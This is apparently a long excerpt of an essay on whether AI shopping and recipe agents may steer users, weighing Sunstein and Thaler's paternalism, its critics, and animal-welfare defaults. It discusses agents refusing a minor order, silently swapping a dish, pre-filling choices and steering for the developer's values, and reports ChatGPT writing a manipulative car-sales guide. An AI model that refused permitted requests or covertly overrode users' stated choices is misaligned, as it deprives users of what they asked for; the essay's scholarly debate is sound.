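Sunstein says choice engines can be more or less paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic one discourages some choices with real obstacles, such as warnings, extra clicks or the question "are you sure you want to?" He calls these "light patterns" when they help the user, as opposed to the "dark patterns" that companies use to sell people things of little value. A highly paternalistic engine forbids a choice or makes it very difficult. The table shows how the view applies to the seven responses to Dana's order.

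| Response | What Dana must do to get the chicken | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Order it | Nothing | Yes |
| Order it and mention the limit | Nothing | Yes |
| Ask first | Answer one question | Yes |
| List a vegetarian curry first | Pick the dish below it | Yes |
| Vegetarian curry unless she objects | Read the message and object in time | Yes, if objecting is easy |
| Swap silently | She can't, because she doesn't know | No |
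| Refuse | Order it somewhere else | No, for something this minor |

Putting the vegetarian curry in the basket is the doubtful case. An employee who dislikes her default pension can change it next month, but if Dana misses the message, she can't undo the swap once the restaurant starts cooking. The argument that some default is unavoidable doesn't support the swap either, since she has already named a dish. The agent's makers would have to show that the swap is good for her and that she can reverse it as easily as she placed the order.

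If every obstacle counts as a burden, an agent's refusal differs from its warnings only in degree. If the agent refuses, Dana can ring the restaurant, which might take less time than clicking through five warnings. But Sunstein and Thaler would deny people a choice that harms nobody else only when it is demonstrably bad for them, and a single chicken curry hardly meets that test. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein accepts that bans and mandates can be justified when people run a high risk of death or otherwise ruin their lives.

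### People who never asked for help

This reasoning doesn't depend on what Dana said in January. The cafeteria director considers what would be good for her customers without asking whether they wish they preferred fruit. An engine could likewise estimate what a customer would choose with better information and more willpower, even if he has never expressed a wish. So libertarian paternalism allows an app to list vegetarian dishes first for the customer who is content ordering meat four times a week, if its makers have good reason to think he would be better off.

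Sunstein's evidence about calorie labels is a reason to be careful with this permission. If an app lists vegetarian dishes first for everyone, the customers who switch may be those who don't much mind what they eat, while someone with a craving scrolls down to the chicken. The app's makers would also have to show that that person would be better off without the meat. Fuel savings can be measured in dollars, but the harm of one chicken dinner to a healthy person is hard to measure and may be close to nothing.

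Thaler and Sunstein propose three ways to choose a default when nobody can measure welfare directly. A planner can pick what most people would choose if they had to, make everyone choose, or pick the default from which the fewest people opt out. The first method would probably keep the usual menu for the general public, since most people don't want to eat less meat, but it could favour vegetarian dishes for customers who have said they want to cut down. The third would require a trial of both defaults to count the opt-outs. Sunstein and Thaler regard a low number as support for a default but not proof, because people may also stay with it out of inertia.

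### Costs to oneself and costs to others

Internalities are harms that the eater's choice does to herself, while externalities are harms it does to others, such as the effects of greenhouse gases. Sunstein thinks choice engines may take account of both, but only steering that aims to reduce internalities is paternalism, because only that steering is meant for the person's own good. If an agent suggests lentils to protect the climate, Dana may have good reason to resent the suggestion, but it isn't paternalistic.

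Sunstein and Thaler use "libertarian benevolence" to mean steering that protects others and leaves people free to refuse. Their example is organ donation. In countries that presume consent, over 90% of people make their organs available, compared with under 20% in the United States, where donors had to opt in. They attribute most of the gap to the default.

Sunstein illustrates externalities in a choice engine with a car-buying service that adds the damage from carbon emissions, which he sets at $100 a ton for simplicity, to the cost of each car. The service could do this by default or only when the buyer asks, and it could show her the rankings with and without the carbon cost. A food app could do the same. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a beef curry causes five kilograms more emissions than a lentil one. At $100 a ton, the difference is 50 cents, which would reorder two dishes that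 Dana likes about equally but not outweigh a strong preference for beef.

Whether harm to animals counts as an externality depends on the definition. Sunstein's examples concern pollution, and in one place he describes externalities as effects on other people, which would exclude animals. A wider definition would include them, and some philosophers defend plant-based defaults for the animals' sake.

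An easy way out is also harder to justify when refusing harms other people. Dana bears most of the consequences if she ignores advice about her health, but ignoring advice about the climate mostly affects others, so respect for her judgement about her own life is not enough reason to make refusing easy. Sunstein allows that choice engines might "nudge or require" consumers to consider externalities.

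Users' own reasons for eating less meat complicate the distinction, since many British meat-reducers named the environment or animal welfare. Suppose Dana limits meat for the sake of the chickens. An agent that pushes her towards lentils because she set the limit is promoting her values, which Dworkin's definition covers as well as her welfare. If the agent's makers instead push lentils to save chickens, whatever Dana thinks, their motive isn't paternalistic. The two agents might behave identically while she keeps the limit, but only the first would stop if she dropped it.

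### Safeguards against bad engines

Sunstein expects some choice engines to serve their users badly. An engine that knows only a person's age and income may give the same advice to people with very different tastes. Language models also show some human biases, and they may have others that nobody has identified. Designers may also be self-interested and use what they know about a customer's weaknesses to sell her more. In 2024 Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car. It produced ten techniques, including false urgency and a decoy model that makes the target car look like good value. It added some remarks about ethics, which a dishonest seller could ignore. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein writes that illiberal AI already exists.

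He asks lawmakers to update consumer protection for AI and to examine choice engines for deception and manipulation. He also suggests restricting hidden fees and "dominated" options, which are clearly worse than another option on offer. He leaves open whether designers should count as fiduciaries, who have a legal duty to put their clients' interests first.

The restriction on dominated options would do little for Dana, because a chicken curry isn't worse than a lentil one in every respect. A rule on hidden fees would help more if it covered commissions, since she could then see whether a restaurant had paid for its place in the list. She can also refuse, which Sunstein and Thaler regard as a safeguard against confused or badly motivated planners. That safeguard works only if she notices the steering and still trusts her own judgement enough to reject it.

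### Freedom that nobody uses

In the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay about *Liberal AI*, Brendan McCord accepts that choice engines may work as Sunstein hopes, and thinks this is their greatest danger. Sunstein draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people should choose for themselves because they know their own circumstances best. An AI system that knows a person's habits and weaknesses better than she does undercuts that argument. McCord replies that Mill also argued that people develop judgement by using it, as they develop muscles. A woman who takes an engine's advice on a car may get a better car, and taking it once does her no harm. If she follows such advice on every important decision for ten years, she will still be free to reject it but may no longer be able to judge when she should.

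McCord expects the effect to reinforce itself. The more often the engine is right, the more sensible it is for Dana to defer to it, and the more she defers, the less practice she gets at deciding for herself. Her wishes also begin to follow its recommendations. Sunstein wants engines to steer people towards what they would choose if they were informed and unbiased, but the engine has to decide what counts as a bias. An engine that treats Dana's pleasure in chicken as a failure of self-control has made a judgement about her values. McCord calls the gradual transfer of such decisions to the system "constitutional drift". He distinguishes agency, the ability to get what one wants, from autonomy, which is deciding for oneself what to want, and argues that an engine can increase agency while reducing autonomy. He adds that people who are used to deferring will be the easiest to exploit.

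If he is right, a low number of opt-outs is weaker evidence than Thaler and Sunstein suppose, because users leave a default alone when they have stopped thinking about it as well as when they are happy with it.

Cosmos Institute's evidence comes from outside shopping. In one study McCord cites, high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on mathematics practice and 17% lower on exams they took without it. This shows that help can get in the way of learning a skill. Choosing dinner takes less skill than mathematics, but people may get better at resisting chicken with practice. The British reducers were also more likely to lapse in restaurants and in company, where a shopping agent may be no help. Dana might keep to her limit at home without getting better at keeping to it elsewhere.

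Sunstein had already answered a related charge, that nudges insult human agency, in *Misconceptions about nudges*. He replied that nudges preserve people's capacity for agency because they leave them free to choose, and that educational nudges, such as calorie labels and warnings, strengthen that capacity. His point about freedom doesn't answer McCord's objection that people can keep a freedom and lose the ability to use it, but his point about education partly does. An agent that mentions Dana's limit or asks whether she wants to exceed it leaves the decision to her, so she gets some practice each time. She gets less practice if the agent reorders the list or fills the basket.

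Sunstein's other work suggests a further reply, which is that people have always delegated some decisions. Sunstein and Thaler note that hiring an agent is one way to cope with one's own limits. Making Dana deliberate over every meal for the good of her character would also be paternalistic. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein imagines letting consumers choose between an engine that keeps things simple and one that explains everything. But he adds that the AI could set this by default, based on its prediction of what they would choose if they were informed and unbiased. The engine would then be making the decision that McCord wants people to keep.

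The objection is weaker against an agent that applies Dana's limit than against one that decides for itself what she ought to eat, because she chose the limit of two and can change it. The contented customer never set a limit, so when an app steers him towards lentils, its makers have chosen both the goal and the means.

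## The case for following the request

An agent that follows the request orders Dana's chicken curry and does nothing else. The best arguments for this design come from critics of libertarian paternalism, Thaler and Sunstein's policy of steering people while keeping every option open. These critics mostly had governments and cafeteria managers in mind, so their arguments need some adjustment to fit a shopping agent.

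### Two readings of "as judged by themselves"

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein promise to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden (2016) argues in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* that Thaler and Sunstein switch between a wide and a narrow reading of this phrase.

On the wide reading, a person's judgement is whatever she would choose if she were fully informed and perfectly rational. Nobody has ever been in this condition, so someone else has to work out what she would choose. Sugden's main example is Thaler and Sunstein's discussion of obesity, where they cite evidence that obesity raises the risk of heart disease and diabetes, and conclude that many Americans' diets can't be the best means to their well-being. They don't identify a mistake in anyone's reasoning, but infer that there must be one because the diet is so unhealthy. Sugden considers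 this plain paternalism, because it replaces the person's judgement with someone else's.

The same inference is easy to make about meat. British health advice recommends a diet low in processed meat. The makers of a food app might see that a customer orders bacon five times a week, conclude that he would order less if he were thinking clearly, and call this his own judgement, although he has never made it.

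On the narrow reading, the judgement is one the person really holds and still acknowledges when she acts against it. Thaler once took a bowl of cashew nuts away from his dinner guests, who were spoiling their appetites, and they thanked him. Sugden agrees that they wanted this help, but he contrasts them with a man he calls Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for years, believing it sensible, until he has a heart attack. An expert may think Bill was wrong all along, but Bill didn't think so and didn't want anyone to nudge him.

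Sugden imagines a questionnaire to suggest how few people resemble the dinner guests. Jane is seriously overweight and knows what dieticians advise, yet she usually chooses cake over fruit. Asked why, she might admit that she always resolves not to have cake but can't resist it when she sees it. She might also say that she loves cake and doesn't care about living to a great age, or that she will eat better when she is older. Or she might say that her friends eat just as much sugar, or that her fat grandparents lived long lives. These answers may involve procrastination or too much trust in personal experience, but in all except the first, Jane thinks she is choosing what is best for her.

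A meat-eater could give nearly the same answers about bacon instead of cake. Sugden later adds the answer that is most awkward for Dana's agent. Jane says she has resolved not to eat cake very often, but she has it when she is in the mood because she doesn't believe in being obsessive about her resolutions. If Dana feels this way about her limit, the Friday curry is not a failure by her own standards.

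Sugden guesses that few people would blame their self-control, but he has no data. The regret that British meat-reducers reported is evidence against his guess for that group. But they were a minority of the meat-eaters in that survey, and people like Bill and Jane may well be the majority of the rest.

People who share a nudge's aim may still not want the nudge. Schramme (2023) points out in *Why Health-enhancing Nudges Fail* that many people value personal relationships without wanting the authorities to assign companions to the lonely. Someone who wants to get fitter might buy a device that prompts her to exercise and still resent a prompt from the government. Dana resembles the buyer, because she herself gave the agent her limit.

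### The rational person inside

The wide reading assumes that a person has consistent preferences underneath her inconsistent choices. An economist who "purifies" her preferences treats the inconsistent choices as mistakes and works out what she would have chosen without them. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this method treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have studied the faults in detail, but nobody has explained how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

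In one experiment they describe, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack, to be delivered a week later, from a menu that included apples and Mars bars. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch, even when the snack was due at the same time of day. Dana may likewise have set her limit after a good lunch in January, and she orders when hungry on a Friday evening. Hunger helps explain why her choices differ, but we can't conclude from it which one is right.

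Infante and colleagues then ask whether perfect reasoning would settle such questions. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but the feelings of an ordinary man called Joe. Like the customers in Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria, Joe takes the cake or the fruit depending on which is at the front. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this may not settle which is better overall. If it doesn't, he makes no mistake by taking whichever is more prominent, and his choices will depend on the display as Joe's do. A cafeteria director who wants to arrange the food according to Joe's "true" preference would then learn nothing from watching SuperReasoner.

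Some economists might identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective part of the mind, and the shell with the fast, automatic part. Infante and colleagues reply that the reflective part evolved later, on top of the automatic one, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to work independently or to have a complete set of preferences. *The Econ within or the Econ above* instead defends purification by appealing to structural rather than procedural rationality, which roughly means asking whether a person's preferences fit together, not how an ideal reasoner would arrive at them. This defence doesn't need an inner agent. But Dana could make her preferences consistent by giving up either chicken or her limit, and consistency alone gives her no reason to choose one over the other.

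Infante and colleagues limit their critique. They accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, as when a household pays more than it needs to for identical energy because the tariffs are complicated, and they object only to relying on preferences that somebody else has to reconstruct. Their objection applies to an engine that estimates from Dana's orders what an ideally rational Dana would eat. An agent that applies a limit she typed in doesn't have to reconstruct anything, though its makers can't justify applying it by claiming that the Dana of January is the rational one.

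### What the software would have to know

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman set most of this philosophy aside. In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), they ask whether policymakers could know enough to help people by those people's own standards, even if the findings of behavioural economics are correct. They borrow the question from Friedrich Hayek, who argued against central planning by pointing out that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people.

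According to Rizzo and Whitman, a policymaker would need to know what people truly prefer, how large each of their biases is, and how those biases interact. He would also need to know what people already do to control themselves, how that would change with outside help, and how all of this varies from person to person. They expect a policymaker without this knowledge to fall back on his own preferences.

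People's efforts at self-control are easy to misread. Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, give the example of a dieter who allows herself dessert at weekends. An observer might think she keeps breaking her diet even though she is following it. Similarly, a customer who avoids meat from Monday to Thursday so that he can enjoy it on Friday would appear to lapse every week to an agent that handled only his Friday orders.

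Correcting one bias can also make things worse if another was offsetting it. Suppose Dana cares too much about tonight's pleasure but also overestimates how much good a vegetarian dinner will do her. The second error offsets the first, so an app that corrected only the second might lead her to eat more meat. People may also compensate elsewhere. Rizzo and Whitman say there is no reliable evidence that cutting down on sugary drinks leads to weight loss, perhaps because people then eat more of other things. Similarly, Dana might feel that eating lentils on Friday entitled her to a burger on Saturday.

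The biases are far from universal. In research that Rizzo and Whitman cite, 15% of a sample put too much weight on the present when choosing between healthy food now and later, and 7% put too much weight on the future. An app that corrected everyone for present bias would be wrong about most of its users.

Rizzo and Whitman also question Sunstein's favourite example, the car buyer who ignores fuel savings. In a study by Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel, researchers explained the savings to car buyers in concrete terms and quizzed them to make sure they had understood. This had no significant effect on what they bought. Rizzo and Whitman think the obvious explanation is that the buyers cared more about styling, legroom or acceleration, though the buyers may instead have forgotten or distrusted the information. Similarly, a shopper who knows the health advice and still buys bacon may do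 so because they like it.

The complaint that one policy can't suit everybody is weaker against a shopping agent than against a legislature, because the agent can treat each customer differently and has a detailed record of what each one buys. But that record is incomplete, and a person may find it hard to put her reasons for an order into words.

Rizzo and Whitman contrast government policies with the "bespoke" resolutions, rewards and diets that people design for themselves. Dana's limit is one of these. Their argument therefore counts against an app that diagnoses her biases, but hardly against one that helps her keep her own rule. They also give a reason to keep such help light, which supports McCord's worry about lost practice. In one study they cite, people who practised self-control for two weeks were better at it afterwards, even in an unrelated area, and those with the least self-control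 gained most.

### Whether mild steering grows

Rizzo and Whitman also argue that gentle paternalism tends to become less gentle. *Paternalist Slopes* (Whitman and Rizzo, 2007) lists several ways this can happen. Policymakers may defer to experts, prefer a simple principle to one with exceptions, or tighten a rule because people evade it. People also get used to each measure, so the next one looks like a small step. The article argues that the theory behind soft paternalism is vague, which makes it hard to say where the steps should stop. In *Little Brother Is Watching You*, Rizzo and Whitman add that the danger is greatest when policymakers share the biases they want to correct in others.

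Thaler made fun of the slippery-slope objection to nudging in *Cato Unbound* (2010), an online magazine. He said his critics had "nudgephobia", the fear of being nudged down a slope while standing on a completely flat surface.

Rizzo and Whitman cite Sunstein as evidence that the slope is real. In 2003 he and Thaler recommended default rules and other measures that people could easily refuse. By 2021 his leading example was a fuel-economy standard, which buyers can't refuse, and he argued that a mandate or ban is sometimes the best policy. This is weak evidence that nudges lead to bans, because Sunstein and Thaler had said from the start that there is no sharp line between soft and hard paternalism, but it does show that their theory can justify much more than nudges.

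In software, the slippery slope might start with a company reminding customers of their limits and finding that many ignore the reminders. It could then list vegetarian dishes first and, once customers were used to that, put them in the basket. Each change would be small, and the company could defend them all as serving the customer's long-term interest. Something similar happened offline when one cafeteria went from making vegetarian meals the default to removing meat. But Dana can stop using a shopping agent more easily than she can leave a country. If she also chooses how forcefully it may act, and the company can't change that setting without asking her, most of the mechanisms Whitman describes would have little effect.

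### Losing control with every option open

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010) accept much of what Thaler and Sunstein say about people's mistakes but object to the remedy. Infante and colleagues, who quote them, report that Hausman and Welch define autonomy as a person's control over her own evaluations and choices. Rational persuasion leaves that control intact, because the person weighs the reasons and decides. Hausman and Welch contrast it with "shaping", which uses flaws in people's decision-making to get them to choose one thing rather than another. A default that works through inertia is an example. The person could have chosen differently, but what she does partly reflects the tactics of whoever set the default.

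If Dana's agent mentions her limit and she decides on lentils, she has responded to a reason. If the agent lists a vegetarian curry first because tired people tend to take the first dish, she may end up with the same dinner, but less of the decision was hers. So Hausman and Welch's argument supports ordering the curry, mentioning the limit or asking about it, and counts against reordering the list or filling the basket. Sunstein would allow all five, as long as refusing is easy.

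The fact that some dish has to come first doesn't justify choosing an order to influence people, since an alphabetical list doesn't exploit anyone's tiredness. But an app that ranks dishes by past orders in the hope of selling more is shaping people's choices too. Dana could ask for the vegetarian dishes to come first, as someone might put the biscuits on a high shelf to eat fewer of them. She would then be using her own inertia for her own purposes and keep control in the sense that matters to Hausman and Welch.

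Infante and colleagues have a different objection. They suspect that the "individual" who loses control when a default influences her is the inner rational agent again, because real people's choices always depend on their psychology. If so, the critics' argument that defaults reduce control conflicts with their argument against assuming such an agent. Hausman and Welch probably don't need to assume one. They need only distinguish influences that Dana would accept as reasons from those she would not, and she would not give "it was at the top of the list" as a reason for choosing her dinner.

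### Sunstein's three kinds of case

In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sunstein (2018) replied to Sugden by sorting nudges according to what the chooser wanted beforehand. The table gives one of his examples of each kind, with a similar case at dinner.

| What the chooser wanted | Sunstein's example | At dinner |
|---|---|---|
| She had a clear preference | Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, and is glad of his doctor's text messages | She wants two meat meals a week, loses count, and is glad of a reminder |
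| She knew she had a self-control problem | Joan wants to drink less, and manages it after learning that four in five students drink at most twice a month | She knows she has had her two meals and struggles to resist a third |
| The nudge created or changed her preference | Gretchen enjoys high-calorie lunches until her cafeteria makes salad more prominent, and then enjoys salad | She is happy with whichever curry the app lists first |

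Sunstein thinks the first two kinds are common and easy to justify. To test Sugden's guess about self-control, he surveyed about 200 people online on whether they had a self-control issue, "large or small". Seventy per cent agreed that they did, although only 15% agreed strongly.

Sunstein concedes that the third kind is harder. If Gretchen would be content with either lunch, the cafeteria can't use her own judgement to decide which to promote. He would then study people's welfare directly, or look at what informed people choose when they have to make an active choice. He adds that her judgement still matters, because the nudge would fail the test if she disliked the salad.

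Sunstein also denies that "as judged by themselves" was meant to rebut the charge of paternalism. He and Thaler embrace a mild paternalism about means, and the phrase limits what that paternalism may do. He compares a nudge to a satnav, which finds the best route to a destination the driver has chosen.

### Sugden's rejoinder

Sugden accepts that the first kind of case is unproblematic and that the second makes sense, but he disputes the survey. A person who has trouble with any habit, however small, could truthfully answer yes to Sunstein's question. The question also began by stating that many people believe they have such a problem, which is itself a nudge. Sugden suggests that a better test is how many people use tools that restrain them. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a "panic button" that locked gamblers out of their accounts for a fixed period, and customers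 locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one in 900. This shows real demand for self-restraint, but far less than Sunstein's 70% would suggest.

For the third kind of case, Sugden uses another of Sunstein's examples. Thomas can't decide whether to have an operation. His doctor stresses what he could lose without it, so he agrees and is satisfied. Suppose he then reads a website about the risks just before the surgery and wishes he had refused. The nudge didn't give him a settled judgement, so his approval straight after seeing the doctor can't prove that it made him better off. An app's makers would have the same problem if they asked customers to rate a lentil dinner straight after eating it and took the ratings as consent to more steering.

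Sugden also rejects the comparison with a satnav, arguing that if hiring a mechanic or following a road map counts as accepting paternalism, the word no longer has any useful meaning. This supports Dana's agent, because she chose the goal when she set her limit, and an agent that reminds her of it is closer to hired help than to a planner.

### Where Dana fits, and a user who only felt bad

Dana fits the first kind of case if she has merely lost count, and the second if she still holds to her limit on Friday but is giving in to the craving. Sugden and Sunstein agree that help can serve her own judgement in both. But if she has dropped the limit, or thinks one extra curry is a sensible exception, she fits neither, and steering her would replace her judgement with the agent's. The agent can find out by asking, which takes her a few seconds and doesn't rely on a flaw in her judgement, so Hausman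 and Welch would have little to object to.

Another user might once have told a chatbot that he felt bad about eating meat, without setting a limit or asking for help. He may have been thinking about animals, his cholesterol or a heavy lunch, or he may have said it only because the conversation had turned to factory farming. An hour later, in front of a menu, he might not have said it. His case is of the third kind at most. If his shopping agent started listing lentils first, he might come to like them and say he was glad, but he might have been just as content with chicken. His remark gives the agent a reason to ask whether he wants to eat less meat, but it doesn't justify acting as though he had already said yes.

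### The cost of always obeying

An agent that simply follows requests is a good default for this user. But Dana asked for help and such an agent never gives it, a problem that the critics' arguments don't remove. In the British survey, the meat meals that reducers regretted come to two or three a week for someone who eats three times a day. An agent that always obeyed would order every one of those meals they requested through it.

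The critics don't need to accept this drawback. Infante and colleagues suggest thinking of citizens as principals and public officials as their agents, and they observe that people who know their choices depend on context might still want their agents to respect those choices. Some people would want that, but Dana said in January that she wanted something else. Her limit was a request too, and an agent that ignores it whenever she is hungry is following only her latest request. How far a standing instruction should bind her on Friday is a separate question. But an agent that orders the curry without mentioning the limit has still chosen between her two requests, and she may not realise this until she counts the week's meals herself.

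## The case for steering for the sake of animals

The arguments so far concern what is good for the user and which of her wishes should count. Some animal advocates think an assistant should favour plant-based food because of the harm meat production does to animals, whatever the user wishes about her own diet.

### Plant-based recipes unless the user asks for meat

*Plant-Based Defaults*, a post written with a language model, makes a proposal of this kind on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. It concerns requests such as "Recommend me a quick dinner", where the user hasn't mentioned what she eats. The assistant would suggest a plant-based recipe, give a reason, and offer to change the recipe and remember her preferences. In the sample reply, it suggests a chickpea and vegetable stir-fry, describes it as healthy, affordable and good for the planet,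 and asks whether the user would like chicken or beef instead. The proposal doesn't cover Dana's Friday order because she named a dish, but it would cover a request for dinner ideas, whether from her or from someone content with eating meat.

The author estimates that the change could spare nine million animals a year. He or she assumes that 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million users ask for a recipe each day, that half of those requests leave the choice open, and that a plant-based default replaces animal products in 30% of the resulting meals. That makes 750,000 meals a day, or about 273 million a year, and the author counts one animal spared for every 30 meals. All these rates are guesses. If the default changed 10% of meals instead of 30%, the total would fall to about three million. The estimate also depends on people cooking what the assistant suggests.

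### What assistants suggest now

The post's claim that assistants usually suggest animal products was based on a small test. The author opened a private browser window, asked ChatGPT for a quick dinner idea and got garlic butter shrimp. Similar requests in other sessions mostly produced animal products too. A reader who repeated the test got garlic butter shrimp all three times, each time with an offer of a vegetarian version. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, suggested salmon to the author and chicken to the reader, with tofu as a possible swap.

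A few answers are weak evidence, because an assistant's answers vary a good deal between attempts. Nutrition Insight's *AI diet plans match on quality but differ on water footprint* describes a study of 45 plans from three assistants, in which two plans from the same prompt could differ by 5 to 8 points on a 45-point scale of diet quality.

Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) describes a much larger test by Seth Wynes of the University of Waterloo and his collaborators. They sent 54,888 prompts to at least six language models, some asking for a recipe and others about cars, heating or climate policy. Of the recipes, 36% were vegetarian and 4% were vegan, so 96% contained some animal product and 60% to 64% contained meat or fish, depending on whether the vegetarian figure includes the vegan recipes. The forum author was right about animal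 products in general, though more than a third of the recipes had no meat.

This pattern resembles what human editors publish. Better Food Foundation (2024) found news outlets whose recipes were mostly meat dishes, and none whose recipes were mostly vegan. *What Can Large Language Models Do for Sustainable Food?* (2025) reports an "omnivore bias" in six models tested on food-design tasks. Wynes and his collaborators worry that assistants that copy today's habits will help entrench them as people do more of their shopping through such software.

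Models recognise animal interests when asked about them. *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals* (2025), a Nautilus essay co-written by the philosopher Peter Singer, reports that GPT-5.1 listed animal welfare among the world's ten most pressing ethical issues in six out of ten attempts. But the essay also reports that models readily give recipes for any animal except cats and dogs. *What would an animal aligned AI be aligned to*, a post from the advocacy group Anima International, similarly reports that most current models call animal welfare important when asked directly but differ widely in whether they defend it once the user pushes back.

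### Why this is not paternalism

Dworkin's definition of paternalism covers only steering meant for the user's own good. Asking a smoker to go outside for the sake of a baby in the room is not paternalistic towards the smoker, and neither is listing chickpeas first for the sake of chickens. One advocate of plant-based defaults has accepted the word "paternalism" for them, but Dworkin's definition makes that concession unnecessary.

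The user's reflective wish then loses the role it had in Brown's argument. It isn't needed to justify steering, because a chicken suffers just as much if the person who eats it is happy with her diet. It isn't sufficient either, because fulfilling it could mean that more animals die. Suppose Dana wants to eat less meat for her health and doesn't count seafood. An agent could serve that wish by suggesting garlic butter shrimp instead of beef stew, but one cow provides hundreds of meals, while a single plate may take a dozen shrimp.

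The fact that the steering isn't paternalistic doesn't make it permissible. Its advocates also can't defend it, as libertarian paternalists could, by pointing out that Dana was glad of the lentils afterwards, if it was never for her benefit. They have to argue instead that farmed animals matter enough to justify the steering and that a software company is entitled to do it.

### The moral claim and the developer's standing

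Singer, Soenke Ziesche and others argue in *AI Alignment*, a paper for the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, that we should prevent harm to animals when we can do so without significant sacrifice. They conclude that developers should give AI systems at least a basic level of concern for animal welfare. The principle applies well to a recipe default, which could reduce suffering on factory farms while requiring a user who wants chicken to answer just one question.

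If harm to animals is as serious as these writers believe, however, it is not obvious why the user should be able to opt out easily. The forum post compares factory farming with hate speech and disinformation, which assistants avoid by default, but nobody proposes that users should be able to opt in to hate speech. Singer's essay in Nautilus gives two reasons for restraint. A household robot that served a family only vegan meals would interfere with their sense of autonomy, and it would soon lose its market share and save no animals. The essay still recommends that the robot "tilt the balance to some degree". Only the first reason would still apply if the robot had no competitors, so a user who wants a lasting right to choose chicken should ask which reason the robot's maker relies on.

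The claim about standing needs its own argument. A person who believes that eating meat is wrong may refuse to cook it, try to persuade her friends, or open a vegetarian restaurant. Her customers know what the restaurant serves and can eat elsewhere. But people go to a general assistant for help with their own plans, and they may not know that its maker has a view about eating meat.

An experiment with travel bookings suggests how a company could put such a view into practice. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, gave ten models booking tools and requests that never mentioned animal welfare. For a user who wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, for example, a model could book a bullfight or a flamenco show. When working for a neutral booking service, the models avoided options that exploit animals in 19% to 65% of cases,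 while picking at random would have avoided them in 65%. When the researchers changed the company's instructions to describe a brand that favours trips good for "the people, animals, and places" they touch, the rate rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model.

The low scores don't prove that the models were indifferent to animals, because the researchers wrote the harmful options to match the requests most closely, and an agent that did as it was told would tend to choose them. The models may also have become kinder to animals only because they were following the new instructions. But the experiment shows that a brand's stated values can change what an agent buys. A real company with such values would presumably advertise them, so its customers would have some reason to expect the steering. Users of a vegetarian society's recipe app would likewise have more reason to expect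 it than users of a general assistant.

OpenAI objects to taking on such a role in a general assistant. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that training models to decide which instructions to obey by the company's own view of the social good would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align* makes the opposite case, that leaving animals out of the principles used in training is also a moral decision. A meat recipe reflects a choice about whose interests count, even if nobody at the company made that choice consciously.

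A company that suggests what most people eat can defend its default to users more easily than one that suggests chickpeas for the animals' sake. Only the first can argue that most users would choose its suggestion if asked, which is one of Thaler and Sunstein's methods for setting a default. An advocate for animals can answer that most diners are the wrong people to consult about harm to chickens, just as most smokers would be the wrong people to consult about smoke in a nursery. Whether that answer succeeds depends on how much chickens matter, so appeals to neutrality can't settle the dispute.

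Some of the problem of standing would disappear if a public body set the rule. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists risk to non-human welfare among the risks it covers. Anima International claims credit in *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* for the campaign that put animal welfare there. But the code prescribes no particular test, and a general reference to welfare does not amount to a public decision about recipes.

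### Contested values and scale

Many users think eating meat is acceptable, and animal advocates disagree among themselves about what to aim for. *What would an animal aligned AI be aligned to* lists some of their disputes, including whether some farmed animals have lives worth living and how to weigh a pig against a shrimp. It cites the research group Rethink Priorities, whose median estimate of a shrimp's capacity for pleasure and suffering is about 3% of a human's, with a range from zero to more than a human's. A company that wanted to recommend the least harmful meat would have to take a position on such estimates.

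A bean stew avoids most of this difficulty, since it involves no pigs or shrimp to compare. But if some farmed animals have good lives, suggesting beans instead of their meat might mean fewer good lives, so the default would need to distinguish between kinds of farm.

The large number of users makes both the benefits and the mistakes of steering bigger. CNA's *Should you take nutrition advice from a chatbot?* cites a survey of 1,000 American adults in which a third had used AI tools to make nutrition or weight-loss plans. A cookbook writer who favours vegetables is one of thousands, but a default in a leading assistant could influence a noticeable share of a country's meals. A company convinced that people should support livestock farmers could use the same power to recommend beef. Advocates who would object to that need to explain why their preferred company may steer people and this one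 may not. They can point to animal suffering, but the company recommending beef will dispute how much weight it deserves.

### Borrowing the user's wish

A designer who expects resistance to a default chosen for the sake of animals can defend it more easily by presenting it as help for the many users who wish to eat less meat. Dana does have this wish, but it may not be the designer's reason for the steering.

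The forum post already shows this kind of mismatch. Its suggested feedback to OpenAI openly states that the motive is animal suffering, but its sample reply gives the user other reasons: health, price and the planet. The suggested feedback also assumes that most users value ethical reflection and self-improvement, and infers that plant-based suggestions would reflect their long-term goals. Sugden criticises *Nudge* for the same thing, crediting people with a judgement they never made.

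Mixed motives are acceptable in themselves. A vegetarian friend may help Dana keep her limit and also be glad that fewer chickens are killed. But the designer can't use her wish to defend steering that it doesn't cover. Dana allowed herself two meat meals a week, so discouraging the first of them needs a different justification. So does steering her after she has dropped the limit, or steering someone who never set one.

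### The lapsed vegetarian

Reversing the wish can reveal a borrowed justification. Suppose Owen was a vegetarian for twelve years and has decided he wants to eat meat again so he can share his family's meals. Meat still disgusts him, and he wishes it didn't. In January he tells his agent that he wants at least two meat meals a week. One Friday, having eaten no meat that week, he orders a lentil curry.

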